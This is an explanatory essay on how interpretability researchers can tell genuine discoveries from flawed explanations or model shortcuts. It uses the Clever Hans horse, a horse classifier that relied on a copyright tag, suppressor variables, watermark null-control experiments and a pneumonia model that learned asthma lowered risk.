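# Interpretability Findings That Contradict Prior Knowledge: Telling Discoveries from Defects

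## Five ways to explain a finding that experts find implausible

Interpretability research studies how a trained machine-learning model gets from its input to its output. Most current models are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a very large collection of numbers that an automatic training procedure has adjusted. Reading those numbers one by one explains almost nothing, so researchers have built tools that summarise them. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) sorts the tools into traditional methods, which score how much each piece of the input contributed to the output, and mechanistic methods, which look for the internal parts that cause a given behaviour. People use both to find faults in models and to learn about a model's subject matter, such as lung disease or algebra. Occasionally a tool returns a finding that contradicts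 prior knowledge, which here means what specialists already believed about the subject, held with as much confidence as that belief deserved.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) described a model of pneumonia deaths in which a history of asthma lowered a patient's predicted risk. Doctors would have expected the opposite. Perhaps the analysts misread the model and it contained no such rule. Perhaps the model learned the rule from some oddity in the hospital records. Or perhaps asthma really does protect people with pneumonia, and the textbooks are wrong.

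### Two links between an explanation and the world

To learn about patients from a model, an analyst has to describe the model correctly, and the model has to correspond to the patients. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, write this as a chain, f ← h* ← g*, where f is the true relation in the world (here, a patient's actual risk of death), h* is the trained model, which approximates f, and g* is the explanation, which approximates h*. Either approximation can fail while the other holds, so an analyst can accurately describe a model that has learned something false or misdescribe one that has learned something true.

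Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction, whether or not that reasoning is any good. They contrast this with plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. They argue that people cannot judge faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. As an illustration, they imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because the more convincing explanations accompany the correct answers, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model works.

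An expert who rejects an explanation because it looks wrong has judged only its plausibility and doesn't yet know whether it describes the model. An expert who accepts one because it looks sensible makes the same mistake, which is harder to notice in that case. Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. An explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so it will mislead on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg would rather ask how far, and on which inputs, an explanation can be trusted. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts this graded view and adds that passing a check is evidence for an explanation only if the check could have refuted it.

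The philosopher Emily Sullivan calls doubt about the other link, from model to world, "link uncertainty". *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) summarises her view that people can learn about the world from a model whose workings nobody fully understands, provided that enough scientific evidence connects it to what it models. With little such evidence, the model offers a "how-possibly" explanation, a mechanism that might be at work. More evidence can turn that into a "how-actually" explanation.

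Oh and Jin argue that even a perfectly accurate model with a perfectly faithful explanation would not establish how a disease works. Imagine two models that both give the right answer for every possible patient, one by steps that mirror the disease and the other by quite different steps. No test of predictions can separate them, because their predictions are identical. Their faithful explanations will differ, but each correctly describes its own model, and neither shows which model shares the structure of the disease. A claim about mechanism therefore needs a premise from outside the model and its explanation, such as an intervention on real patients or a well-supported theory (or, in mathematics, a proof). Someone who only wants accurate predictions does not need the model to share the disease's structure.

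### What the basic methods measure

An attribution is a score for how much something contributed to a model's output. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) applies the term to input features such as pixels or words, to training examples, and to internal components such as neurons. In a spam filter, the word "free" might have a large positive attribution and "meeting" a small negative one. A heatmap, or saliency map, displays these scores over an image. For a bird classifier, it might highlight the beak. Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heatmap as a testable claim. If the beak drove the decision, erasing the beak should change the decision.

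A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a network's activations, the numbers it computes internally for a given input. If a probe can predict from a language model's activations whether a sentence is in the past tense, those activations contain information about tense, but the model may not use it.

Activations are hard to read directly, partly because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation vector x as a longer list of features h, most of them zero, and then rebuilds x from that list. In the version that Cirillo and colleagues set out,

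h = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec h + b_dec,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the matrices W and offsets b are what training adjusts. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁. The left-hand term penalises a poor reconstruction x̂, the right-hand term penalises switching on many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. The hope is that each feature then matches one thing a person can name, say legal language.

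Ablation means removing or silencing a part of the network to see what changes. Researchers set the part's activation to zero, to its average over many inputs, or to its value on a different input. Cirillo and colleagues illustrate the last method with a sound classifier. While the network processes a clip of rain, they replace the activation of one early module with its activation from a clip of a vacuum cleaner, and the network's answer changes from rain to vacuum cleaner.

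A circuit is a set of connected parts of a model that together carry out one computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes it as a sparse subgraph of the model's computational graph that explains how the model implements a specific behaviour. For example, when a language model completes "Anna gave Ben the book, so Ben thanked", one part might detect that Ben occurs twice and another might suppress the repeated name, which leaves Anna as the answer. Those two parts and the connection between them would be a circuit.

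### The five readings

Suppose one of these methods has produced a result that the experts find implausible. There are five readings of it:

1. The explanation does not describe the model.
2. The explanation does describe the model, but people have read more into it than the method measures.
3. The model uses a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the data at hand but not where the intended task requires.
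4. The pattern that the model uses is real but has another cause, which makes the model unsafe for its intended use.
5. The prior was wrong or incomplete.

Reading 1 covers misleading interventions as well as faulty software. An intervention can have the effect the researcher hoped for and still misrepresent the network, because it sends a signal along a route that the network does not normally use. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) discusses a case in which an edit changes the model's answer by activating a dormant pathway. Ablation can produce the opposite error. If a network has a backup route, ablating a feature that it does use may change nothing, so the feature looks unnecessary.

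Under reading 2, the calculation is correct. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a linear model that predicts mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index is not an input, yet one common attribution method gives it some of the credit. The paper compares two methods based on the Shapley value, an idea from game theory. The Shapley value considers every order in which a person's features could be revealed and credits each feature with the average change in the model's expected output when that feature is revealed. The two methods differ in how they treat the features still hidden. The "interventional" version breaks the correlations between known and hidden features. In a linear model it gives feature i the credit β_i(x_i − μ_i), its coefficient times its distance from the average, so a feature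 the model doesn't use gets none. The "observational" version keeps the correlations, so body mass index gets credit because it is informative about waist circumference.

Suppose waist and body mass index are each scaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, both are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.8, and the model outputs the waist value alone. For a person who scores 1 on both, learning body mass index first raises the expected output from 0 to 0.8, while learning it after waist changes nothing. The observational credit for body mass index is the average of these two changes, 0.4, and waist gets the remaining 0.6, even though the model uses only waist.

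Chen and colleagues call the interventional answer true to the model and the observational one true to the data. A refused loan applicant needs the first, to learn what the bank's model used, while a biologist hunting for genes may prefer the second, which spreads credit over everything informative. The mistake is to take the 0.4 to mean that the model uses body mass index. If the score was presented as a description of the model, this case could fall under reading 1 instead, because the boundary between the two readings depends on what the method's users thought they were getting.

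Researchers can easily claim too much from the other methods as well. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort claims using computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder. The lowest rung is association (A goes with B), the next is intervention (changing A changes B), and the highest is the counterfactual (in this case, B would have been different had A been different). Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one.

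| Method | What a positive result supports | What people are tempted to conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | The output is sensitive to this feature on this input | The feature matters in general |
| Probe | A classifier can read the concept from the activations | The network computes with the concept |
| Sparse autoencoder | A sparse set of features rebuilds the activations | These are the network's own concepts, and the only such set |
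| Ablation | Changing this part changes behaviour on the tested inputs | The behaviour is impossible without this part |
| Circuit | One set of parts can produce the behaviour | This is the only circuit for it |

The habit is common. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. They attributed this more to the field's unsettled vocabulary than to bad results. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) examined ten papers and found none with a section on the assumptions that its causal claims needed. They complain that researchers report good scores on validation metrics as if these could substitute for the assumptions.

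In reading 3, the explanation accurately describes a flawed model. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates shortcuts with a toy task of telling stars from moons. In the training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are in the other two corners. A simple network learns the positions and ignores the shapes. It does very well on new images with the same layout but drops to guessing once the objects move. Similarly, a network that has seen cows mostly in pastures may miss one on a beach. Held-out test data from the same source cannot expose these shortcuts, since they work there too. Geirhos and colleagues also concede that the "intended solution" is in the eye of the beholder. Nothing in the star-and-moon images indicates that the network should use shape rather than position.

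Reading 4 often involves a confounder, something that influences both a feature and an outcome, so that the two are associated without one causing the other. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, use Portuguese school records in which pupils' language grades predict their mathematics grades. The association is real, but a third factor, perhaps the parents' education, could be raising both. If so, extra language lessons would not improve mathematics grades. They stress that, without further assumptions, interpreting a predictive model reveals only associations. The asthma rule also belongs under reading 4, although its hidden factor, unusually intensive care, was a consequence of having asthma and so not a confounder in the textbook sense.

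Shortcuts and confounded patterns overlap, so it helps to ask what would expose the problem. External validation, which means testing the model on data that other people collected elsewhere, catches a shortcut that depends on one hospital's habits but misses a pattern that holds in every hospital. Oh and Jin imagine radiographers everywhere positioning sick patients differently from healthy ones. A model that relies on posture instead of disease would then pass every external test. To expose it, researchers would need images of sick patients positioned like healthy ones. Ordinary data would not include any, so researchers would have to alter an image or find a ward that images everyone in the same position.

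Only reading 5 makes the finding a discovery. *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (Qu, Arguello and Wang, 2024) gives two examples from Amazon product reviews. The word "problems" predicts a positive review, presumably because contented buyers write that they had none. In reviews of car parts, "fit" predicts a negative review, because buyers expect a part to fit and mention fit mainly when it doesn't. People already knew what "fit" means but had not thought about when reviewers use it.

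Qu and colleagues separate such cases from anomalies in the training data partly by checking whether the feature still predicts on test data. That rules out flukes, but a shortcut would pass the same test, so the test alone cannot establish reading 5. Reading the reviews and finding the complaints about parts that did not fit gives more persuasive evidence. This evidence also needs some care, because people are good at inventing reasons. Qu and colleagues mention earlier work in which readers made up explanations for words that researchers had highlighted at random.

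### Findings about the world and findings about the model

In all the examples under readings 3 to 5, someone used a model to learn about cows, pupils or car parts. Other findings are about the model itself. For example, a researcher may want to know how a network adds two numbers, and the answer is interesting even if nothing else adds that way. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, call these beyond-model and within-model discovery. In their view, a mechanism found inside a model is at first only a source of hypotheses about the outside world, and evidence from outside the model is needed to determine whether any of them is true.

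The same result can succeed as a finding about the model and fail as a finding about the world. If an analyst shows that a network recognises cows by the grass, the result is true and useful as a fact about the network but worthless as zoology. Freiesleben and colleagues describe the difference as one of attitude. An auditor distrusts the model and checks it against known facts or standards, while a scientist trusts the model and hopes to learn from it. They add that the scientist should trust the model only after several rounds of auditing.

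A finding about the model itself involves only the link from explanation to model, not the link from model to world. The prior is what researchers already believed about how networks work, and a "defect" here is a peculiarity of one model or one tool mistaken for a general fact about networks. Researchers can expose a peculiarity of the model by repeating the training from a different random starting point, and a peculiarity of the tool by trying a second method. The results may well be mixed. Hu and colleagues point out that different models can carry out the same algorithm with different parts, so a claim about a particular neuron might fail to replicate even though the claim about the algorithm holds up.

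## A horse classifier that relied on a copyright tag

The Clever Hans effect, in which right answers come from an unintended cue, is named after a horse that the mathematics teacher Wilhelm von Osten exhibited in Berlin in the early 1900s. Hans seemed to read, count, do sums and identify musical notes, and gave most of his answers by tapping a hoof. A commission of experts looked for trickery in 1904 and found none. In *Clever Hans* (1907), the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes the experiments that explained the performance.

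Pfungst varied whether the questioner knew the answer. In one test, he showed Hans cards with numbers on them and asked for that many taps. Hans was right in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew the number, and in 8% of 49 trials when only Hans could see the card. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the total. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, compared with 29 of 31 when the questioners knew the total. Across all the tasks, Hans succeeded 90–100% of the time with an informed questioner and at most 10% of the time with an uninformed one. Pfungst alternated the two conditions, so tiredness or a bad mood could not explain the failures.

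He then looked for the source of the help. With large blinders on, Hans answered 89% of questions correctly in the 56 trials where he could see the questioner and 6% in the 35 where he could not. An earlier test of 108 trials with smaller blinders had given a less clear result, because Hans kept straining to see around them. In 39 of those trials, nobody could tell whether he had seen the questioner, and he answered 72% of the 39 correctly. Von Osten counted them as trials without sight, which raises the success rate for that group from 24% to about 53% and makes vision look unimportant. An ablation that only partly removes a feature can mislead researchers in the same way.

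The cue was a tiny movement of the questioner's head. After asking a question, the questioner leaned slightly forward, and Hans began to tap. At the right number, the questioner's head jerked up a little, and Hans stopped. Von Osten didn't know he was doing this. Some people suspected that the questioner was reacting to the horse, so observers with stopwatches timed both movements. The head usually moved first for Pfungst and one other questioner, but the timings were mixed for von Osten, whose movements were the smallest. Pfungst got better evidence by controlling the cue himself. When he suppressed the movement, Hans failed, and when he made it deliberately, he could get any number of taps he wanted.

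Hans's public performances could hardly have revealed any of this, because the people questioning him normally knew the answers. The cue was present at every show, just as a shortcut is present in held-out test data.

### The tag in the corner

*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes an image classifier that had the same fault with pictures of horses. The pictures came from PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs that researchers had used for years to compare classifiers on 20 kinds of object.

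They compared two classifiers. One used Fisher vectors, an older technique that measures many small patches of a greyscale image, records how they differ from 256 typical kinds of patch, and passes the result to a linear classifier. It does this for the whole image and for seven smaller areas within it. The other was a deep neural network trained first on ImageNet, a much larger collection, and then on PASCAL photographs.

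Lapuschkin and colleagues report an average precision on horses of 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier and 81.6% for the deep network, so the two did about equally well. Average precision approaches 100% when a classifier ranks nearly all the photographs with horses above those without. On sheep, the scores were further apart, at 49.6% and 74.0%. Anyone going by the horse scores would have assumed that both classifiers had learned what a horse looks like.

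To see what each classifier responded to, the researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation. This attribution method starts with the output score and passes it backwards through the network, one layer at a time, until it reaches the pixels. At each step, a neuron's share of the score, called its relevance, goes to the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) R_j

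Here R_j is the relevance of neuron j, z_ij is the contribution of neuron i to neuron j, and the sum over k covers all the inputs to neuron j. If a neuron has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, the inputs receive relevances of 4 and 2. A neuron that feeds several others adds up the relevance it receives from each. In the basic version no relevance is lost, so the relevances of all the pixels sum to the original score. The Fisher vector classifier has no chain of neurons leading back to single pixels, so the method divides its score among the image patches and spreads each patch's share evenly over the patch's pixels, which makes the heatmap coarser.

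The deep network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted the bottom left corner, where there was a copyright tag. When the researchers checked the photographs, they found such tags in about a fifth of the horse pictures, which came from the same horse-themed online archive. Apparently nobody had noticed the tags in years of using the benchmark.

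Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) had already reported the tag in *Analyzing Classifiers*, after looking at individual and average heatmaps. The 2019 paper, by largely the same team, added a way to search a whole dataset without someone inspecting every heatmap. The method, spectral relevance analysis, shrinks each heatmap to a small grid (20 by 20 here), links it to the most similar heatmaps, and looks for groups with many links within them and few between them. A person then examines the groups. For the Fisher vector classifier, the horse heatmaps fell into four groups: a horse with a rider, a tag in an upright picture, a tag in a wide picture, and the wooden hurdles of a showjumping course. Neither the photographs themselves nor the deep network's heatmaps split up this way.

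The team already knew about the tag, so finding it again was only a modest test of the clustering. The aeroplane pictures were a better test. The deep network needed square images, so the software filled the gaps by repeating the pixels at the border, which for aeroplanes mostly produced strips of plain blue. Clustering revealed that the network's heatmaps highlighted these strips, which the researchers had missed when checking heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. When they filled the gaps differently, the network's output changed a great deal. However, *Ensuring medical AI safety* notes that the clustering works only for cues that occupy a definite place in the image.

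Lapuschkin and colleagues tested whether the Fisher vector classifier depended on the tag, much as Pfungst had tested the head movement. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, it classified the car as a horse. Removing the tag made almost no difference to the deep network. They also compared the test set's horse pictures with and without the tag. The Fisher vector classifier recognised a considerably larger share of the tagged ones, while the deep network did about equally well on both.

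This is reading 3, a shortcut, and the verdict is about as firm as these verdicts can be, because copyright tags are clearly not a genuine sign of horses. The mistaken prior was to treat a high benchmark score as evidence that a classifier could recognise horses. Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest two reasons why only one classifier relied on the tag. The Fisher vector method describes each area of the image separately, which makes it easy to rely on a corner. It was also trained on only a small set of photographs, while the deep network had already been trained on ImageNet images that included zebras and sorrel horses.

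### Inputs that a model needs but that predict nothing

In this case, the heatmap helped researchers find a real fault. But a method can also highlight a feature that the model isn't using as evidence for its answer, because a model's output can depend on an input that is not evidence for that answer.

Suppose someone wants to know the weight of a parcel's contents, z, without opening it. A scale gives the total weight, x₁ = z + d, where d is the weight of the packaging. A label gives the packaging weight, x₂ = d. Express every weight as a difference from its average, and let z and d be independent, each with variance 1. The target is y = z. The best linear model has the weights (1, −1), because

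x₁ − x₂ = (z + d) − d = z,

which is exactly right every time. Yet x₂ has no correlation with the target, since Cov(x₂, y) = Cov(d, z) = 0. Someone who knew only the weight of the packaging could do no better than guess the average.

An input like x₂ is a suppressor variable. It is unrelated to the target but helps the model remove noise from another input that is related. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) gives a general version of this example, in which the weights and noise levels can take any non-zero values. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example, in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a good model may need a patient's age to judge whether a reading is high for that patient. Age would then get a large weight,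 and a doctor might decide that the model was faulty or, worse, that it had discovered a new risk factor.

Without x₂, the best available prediction is x₁/2 and the variance of the error rises from 0 to ½, so in that sense the parcel model uses x₂. Typing in the wrong packaging weight also changes the output. But repacking the contents in a heavier box raises x₁ and x₂ by the same amount, so the output stays the same. Haufe and colleagues think such cases cast doubt on the whole notion of a model "using" a feature. For this section, it is enough to conclude that the model uses x₂ in its calculation, but not as a sign of heavy contents.

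Most common attribution methods give suppressors some of the credit. According to the same paper, layer-wise relevance propagation just reads off the model's weights when the model is linear. The two Shapley methods from the previous section also credit suppressors. For a parcel with average contents (z = 0) in packaging one unit heavier than average (d = 1), the model's output is 0. The interventional method credits x₁ with 1 and x₂ with −1. The observational method credits them with 0.25 and −0.25 if the weights of the contents and packaging are normally distributed. Both calculations are correct, but neither shows that x₂ is useless on its own.

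Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014), proposed a remedy for linear models. Rather than interpret the weights, they convert them into a "pattern" that shows how each input varies with the model's output. For a model with a single output ŷ, the pattern is

a = Σ_x w / Var(ŷ),

where w holds the weights and Σ_x is the covariance matrix of the inputs. In the parcel example, x₁ has variance 2, x₂ has variance 1 and their covariance is 1. Multiplying gives 2·1 + 1·(−1) = 1 for x₁ and 1·1 + 1·(−1) = 0 for x₂. The output has variance 1, so the pattern is (1, 0), and the suppressor has disappeared.

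The pattern can mislead in the opposite direction from the weights, though, by highlighting an input that the model ignores. If we add a second, unreliable estimate of the contents, x₃ = z + e, where e is independent noise, the best model ignores it because x₁ − x₂ is already exact. But x₃ still varies with the output, so its entry in the pattern is 1, the same as for x₁. In the terms that Chen and colleagues used for Shapley values, the weights are true to the model and the pattern is true to the data. The pattern is also a single summary for a whole dataset and was designed for linear models. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) tries to extend the idea to non-linear ones.

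Suppressors also complicate the sports car test. Changing x₂ alone changes the parcel model's output, so a changed prediction does not prove that the edited feature was acting as evidence. The case against the horse classifier is stronger because the researchers also counted the tags and found that they appeared more often with horses in the data. Adding the tag also pushed the classifier towards "horse". Together, these findings show that the classifier used the tag as a shortcut.

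### Watermarks that stood out whether or not they mattered

Lapuschkin and colleagues had no comparison model that had seen the same tags but couldn't use them to classify images. Such a model would have been a null control, which is a case known to lack the mechanism in question and put through the same analysis. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, built two null controls. They trained networks on three versions of a set of 9,600 photographs, half of cats and half of dogs. In the first version, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was informative. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it was uninformative. The third had no watermarks.

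The networks trained with the informative watermark learned to rely on it. Clark and colleagues scored each network by the chance that it would rank a random picture of one animal correctly against a random picture of the other, where 0.5 is guessing. These networks scored 0.92 on pictures with the informative watermark but only 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. Networks trained with the uninformative watermark scored about 0.89 on every version of the pictures.

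The researchers then made heatmaps with five attribution methods, including two variants of layer-wise relevance propagation with the settings from the 2019 study. For each picture, they divided the average importance inside the watermark's area by the average over the whole image. A ratio of 1 means that the area was no more important than average. If heatmaps show what a network has learned, the ratio should be high for the networks that relied on the watermark and much lower for the others.

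In fact, the ratio was about 2 when the picture contained the watermark and about 1 when it didn't, whatever the network had learned. Depending on the method, the presence of the watermark explained 45–67% of the variation in the ratio. Whether the watermark had been informative or uninformative in training explained 2–3%. This difference was in the expected direction but too small for anyone looking at a heatmap to use. The ratio was highest for networks trained on pictures without watermarks. An edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the network at all, produced pictures similar to the heatmaps.

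Clark and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps mostly track salience, or how much something stands out. To test what kind of salience matters, they reversed the coding of brightness so that darker pixels had higher numbers. The pictures contained the same information, and newly trained networks did as well as before. Yet two of the five methods now gave the watermark less importance than they gave the same area without it, and a third did so for two of the three kinds of network. These three methods seem to respond largely to the size of the numbers in the input. The other two still highlighted the watermark, presumably because of its sharp edges. Each group included one of the two variants of layer-wise relevance propagation.

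A second experiment used 30,000 pictures of animals and vehicles and changed the lightness of the entire image. In the informative version, the researchers darkened half of the animal pictures and brightened half of the vehicle pictures. Networks trained on these pictures scored 0.97 on new pictures altered the same way but 0.64 when darkening and brightening were equally common in both classes, so they depended heavily on lightness. For four of the five methods, however, the share of importance that went to lightness rose in bright pictures and fell in dark ones for all the networks. Deconvolution, an older method, gave lightness extra importance in both darkened and brightened pictures, but only for networks trained when lightness was informative. It did not make this distinction in the watermark experiment.

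There are some limits to how far these results reach. Clark and colleagues tested one standard type of network, with each method at its default settings, and did not test Fisher vectors. They also took the absolute value of every score, which erases the difference between evidence for "dog" and evidence for "cat". A heatmap that kept the signs might separate the networks better. Still, plenty of people look at heatmaps much as this study did, asking only which parts light up. (Tests on untrained networks, which a later section describes, raise a similar worry.)

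The 2019 conclusion that the classifier relied on the tag still holds, because it rests on the edited pictures and the count of tags. After the new study, however, the heatmap no longer counts as good evidence by itself. A bright patch might appear over the tag even if the classifier did not use it, so the heatmap was useful mainly for suggesting what to edit. In the 2026 study too, the drop in accuracy, rather than the heatmaps, revealed the shortcut.

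Salience cannot fully explain the 2019 result either. The tag was equally visible to both classifiers, but the deep network's heatmap did not highlight it. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers used different variants of relevance propagation for the two classifiers, but it suggests that heatmaps need not highlight a small tag for every model.

The 2019 claims that rest on heatmaps alone are now more doubtful. Both classifiers recognised horses more often in pictures with hurdles. Lapuschkin and colleagues concluded from the heatmaps that only the Fisher vector classifier used the hurdles, while the deep network responded to horses photographed from the front in mid-jump. They may well be right, but to be confident we would need to test the deep network on the same pictures with the hurdles edited out.

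### Models without labels, and attempts at a cure

Models that learn without labels can also rely on cues like the copyright tag, even though they have no "horse" label to reward them for noticing it. *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (Kauffmann et al., 2025) found this problem to be widespread, both in models that learn general-purpose descriptions of images and in models that detect anomalies. The general-purpose models are a particular concern because other people build classifiers on top of them and may inherit their cues without ever seeing the original data. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer et al., 2025) points to large pathology models that encode which scanner or laboratory procedure produced a tissue image, with severe effects on later diagnoses. The paper argues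 that neither greater size nor training without labels solves the problem.

Once researchers have found a cue, they can try to stop a model from using it. If nearly all the tagged pictures show horses, the model has little reason to learn that the tag is irrelevant, and most remedies try to supply that reason. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five of them on image classifiers:

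| Method | What it does |
|---|---|
| Group distributionally robust optimisation | Trains the model to do well on whichever group it currently handles worst, such as horses without a tag |
| Deep feature reweighting | Retrains only the last layer, on a small sample in which the cue and the class are unrelated |
| Projective class artifact compensation | Finds the direction in the activations that corresponds to the cue and removes it |
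| Right-reason class artifact compensation | Penalises the model during training for being sensitive to that direction |
| Counterfactual knowledge distillation | Generates altered images, has a teacher check them, and retrains the model on the results |

In the last method, a generator alters a picture until the classifier changes its answer. If merely erasing the tag changed "horse" to "not horse", a teacher, either a person or another model, confirms that the horse is still there, and the altered picture is added to the training set with the label "horse". After enough such pictures, the tag no longer predicts the label. Bender and colleagues tested this on five datasets. In one, which closely resembles the horse case, they pasted a copyright tag onto portraits and varied its opacity depending on whether the person was smiling. They report that their method outperformed the alternatives,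 with especially large gains when data were scarce and the false cue was strong.

Delzer and Bender deliberately made the test hard by using little data and a cue that almost always accompanied the class in both the training and validation data. They found that the three methods that use explanations generally did better than the two that don't, and that counterfactual knowledge distillation improved models most consistently. Bender helped create that method, so a team with no stake in it needs to confirm the result. Other groups' comparisons, which did not include the method, have been less encouraging. Delzer and Bender acknowledge that some found ordinary training did as well as the leading remedies of the time.

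Bender and colleagues also describe two practical obstacles. First, every method in the table except counterfactual knowledge distillation needs someone to mark which pictures contain the cue. Doing this by hand is often infeasible, so the researchers also tried spectral relevance analysis, which struggled when the cue was complex or when very few pictures broke the pattern. Second, it is hard to know whether a remedy has worked. Developers usually choose between versions of a model by their accuracy on validation data, but if those data contain the same cue, a model that still relies on it will score highest. The researchers suggest choosing by how often the teacher accepts the altered pictures as genuine changes of class.

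Sometimes the network has no defect to fix. In the watermark experiment, networks trained with the uninformative watermark did equally well with and without it at test time, although their heatmaps highlighted it strongly. Clark and colleagues point out that a developer who trusted those heatmaps might try to fix such a network, and could make it worse by removing its ability to classify images accurately despite the watermark.

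## A pneumonia model in which asthma lowered the risk of death

The program that learned the asthma rule writes its results as if-then statements, so the researchers knew without a heatmap that the model contained the rule and only had to work out why.

The program belonged to a project in Pittsburgh in the mid-1990s. Pneumonia had caused more than 900,000 hospital admissions in the United States in 1987, and the researchers wanted to identify patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) describes their data on 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia in 78 hospitals. The researchers had 46 features for each patient, chosen by clinical experts, including age, other illnesses, blood tests and chest X-ray findings. About 11% of the patients died. The team trained eight kinds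 of model on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

Sending home a patient who then dies is far worse than admitting one who would have recovered anyway, so accuracy was a poor measure of a model. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes how the rule learner generated many rules, such as "if systolic blood pressure is below 60, predict high risk", and then chose the set with the lowest total misclassification cost. When both kinds of error counted equally, the chosen rules were right about 90% of test patients, but almost 10% of the patients they labelled low-risk had died. When a missed death counted 30 times as much as a false alarm, accuracy fell to 45%. The rules now labelled only 1,521 patients low-risk, and 15 of them had died, which met the clinicians' target of about 1%.

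According to Caruana and colleagues, this rule learner produced the asthma rule. The project's most accurate models were neural networks trained on the same data, and they had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The researchers knew several ways to correct a network for asthma, such as retraining it without the asthma patients, but they worried because they couldn't see what else it had learned. If pregnant women also received especially intensive care, for example, the network might recommend sending them home too. The team chose logistic regression for use with patients. It had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but they could correct that by changing one weight.

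They gave up little accuracy on this dataset, although the network's advantage was much larger on another. Cooper and colleagues compared the eight models by the share of predicted survivors who died, and the shares were all within one percentage point of each other. They estimated that a study would need between about 27,000 and 2.6 million patients to distinguish logistic regression reliably from the other methods.

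### A model that doctors can read

In 2015, Caruana and colleagues returned to the same patients with a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ_j f_j(x_j) + Σ_{i≠j} f_ij(x_i, x_j)

y is 1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise, so E[y] is the probability of death, p. The function g converts p into log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The baseline is β₀, each f_j is a curve for one feature, and each f_ij is a surface for a pair of features. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pairs. The software builds the curves from many small decision trees, then looks for pairs that explain some of the remaining error. It kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, so the model consists of 56 graphs.

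To read a curve, a doctor finds the patient's value on the horizontal axis and reads off the height, which is the amount that the feature adds to the log odds of death. The baseline log odds are about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% chance of death. The age curve is flat at about −0.27 up to the age of 50, crosses zero at about 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. If all the other terms add up to zero, the model gives a 40-year-old a risk of about 8% and an 86-year-old about 14%. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point, and an increase of one point would raise a risk of 10% to about 23%. The error bars on the graphs come from refitting the model to 100 random resamples of the patients.

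The table shows how well the models ranked patients, on the same scale as in the watermark experiment, where guessing scores 0.5. The second task was to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using 3,956 features and training data from almost 200,000 patients.

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
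| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The differences for pneumonia are small, but the additive models were readable and performed no worse. In a later talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) also said the new model performed as well as the best of the project's neural networks.

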